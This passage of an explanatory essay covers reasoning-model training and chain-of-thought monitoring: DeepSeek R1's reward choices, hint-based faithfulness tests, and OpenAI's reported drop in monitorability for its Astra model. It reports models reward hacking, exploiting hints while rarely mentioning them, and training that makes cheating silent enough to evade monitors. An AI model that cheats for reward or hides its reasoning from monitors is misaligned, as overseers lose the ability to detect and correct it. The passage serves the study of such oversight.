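DeepSeek gave three reasons for not rewarding steps. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a learned judge of steps invites reward hacking, in which the model produces text that scores well without being correct. DeepSeek agreed that such judges are good at ranking finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had found, and said that its own failure with the method did not prove it unworkable.

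R1-Zero also had weaknesses that a reward on answers did not correct. Its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built from the same base with conventional training. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language, although this reward slightly reduced performance. Where no rule could check the answer, DeepSeek used learned models to judge helpfulness and safety. It used those rewards for general answers only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

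Worked solutions proved valuable again. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards for more than 10,000 training steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. Another copy of the same base model, trained to imitate 800,000 responses written by R1, scored 72.6%. DeepSeek had used outcome rewards to train R1, but the smaller model learned more from R1's worked solutions than from rewards for its own answers.

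By 2026, teaching material treated outcome rewards as the natural choice for mathematics and programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that step rewards are unnecessary in these fields because answers can be checked reliably, but that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

### Whether written steps are an interface

In a cascade, the translator receives only the transcript, but a language model writing its answer can draw on the question and its own internal activity as well as its written steps. It may therefore reach the answer by a route that those steps leave out, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning need not match internal reasoning, except in strictly modular systems.

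Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

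Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged least often, at 35.5%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these influences. Young takes the gap as evidence that models suppress the information, though final answers may omit it just because they are short.

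Such percentages depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, 20 points more than Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. Large differences are more informative. The non-reasoning DeepSeek model in Chua and Evans's test described the cue's influence only 7% of the time. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make its text a better guide to what influenced its answer, even without rewards for honesty.

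A more direct test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Text that doesn't affect the answer can't serve as an interface, even if it looks sensible. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

Engineers can force the answer to depend on the text by having the model write a program and running it on a separate interpreter. This works only for problems that people can express as programs. Even then, the model could work out the answer internally and write a program that only prints it.

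### How training changes the text

Monitors that read the chain of thought may catch misbehaviour even if the text is incomplete, because a model that plans in words reveals some of its plans. Training can destroy this advantage. Suppose that a model cheats in 100 solutions and mentions the cheating in 60 of them. If developers penalise only those 60, the other 40 keep their full reward, and training makes silent cheating more common. The monitor then finds fewer problems even though the cheating continues.

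Developers can hide the chain of thought from whatever computes the reward. DeepSeek scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but included the reasoning when it judged safety. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct pressure on it, but some indirect pressure may remain because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to omit something from its answers may start to omit it from its reasoning too. Chua and Evans found some evidence that reward models make responses less faithful.

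Outcome rewards alone don't make the text informative. In another experiment that Young describes, Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, and the models learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A monitor would have missed the behaviour, but because the rate stayed low rather than falling, it is weak evidence that the training caused the models to leave the hints out.

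The most prominent recent case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

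OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, but that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and takes this to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring to the extent that the tests detect violations from the model's actions rather than from what the model writes about them.

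Changes in architecture could matter as much as rewards. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly to allow more computation between one written word and the next. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until none of a model's reasoning appears in words.

### Workflows and trained agents

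Developers face the same choice when a language model acts as an agent, for instance to find out whether iron supplements help a particular group of patients. They can fix the steps in advance in a hand-built workflow, where one call to the model finds the trials, another extracts the doses and results, a third judges the quality of each trial, and a fourth writes the conclusion. Or they can train an agent on whole tasks, so that it chooses each step and is rewarded for the finished report.

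The workflow's text is closer to a true interface because engineers control what each call receives. If the fourth call gets only the extracted results, it can't use a misleading sentence from one trial's abstract, though it can still use whatever the model learned about iron during training. Young cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that splitting a question into smaller ones made the written reasoning more faithful.

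The trained agent's advantage is that it can change course. If a workflow has four independent steps that are each right 90% of the time, it succeeds about 66% of the time. An agent that carries out the same steps, but notices half of its mistakes and retries those steps once, would succeed about 80% of the time. Engineers can program the same retries into a workflow, but only for the kinds of mistake they foresee.

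DeepSeek's results offer indirect evidence of how much a fixed procedure can achieve. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an older model without outcome training, from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. DeepSeek attributes the gap to R1's ability to go back and correct itself, whereas separate attempts can't build on one another, but the two models also differ in other ways. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like those used in Go programs, but there were too many possible continuations and it couldn't train a good enough judge of partial solutions. A fixed procedure still helped after outcome training, as voting among several of R1's answers raised its score to 86.7%. These are mathematics problems with a single correct answer, so they are a poor guide to agents that use tools over many hours.

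Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome supervision if a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision otherwise. An agent that repairs software can at least run the program's tests after each attempt. Nobody has a quick test of whether a review of iron supplements reached the right conclusion, so the developers of an agent that writes such reviews have to judge how it found and weighed the trials.
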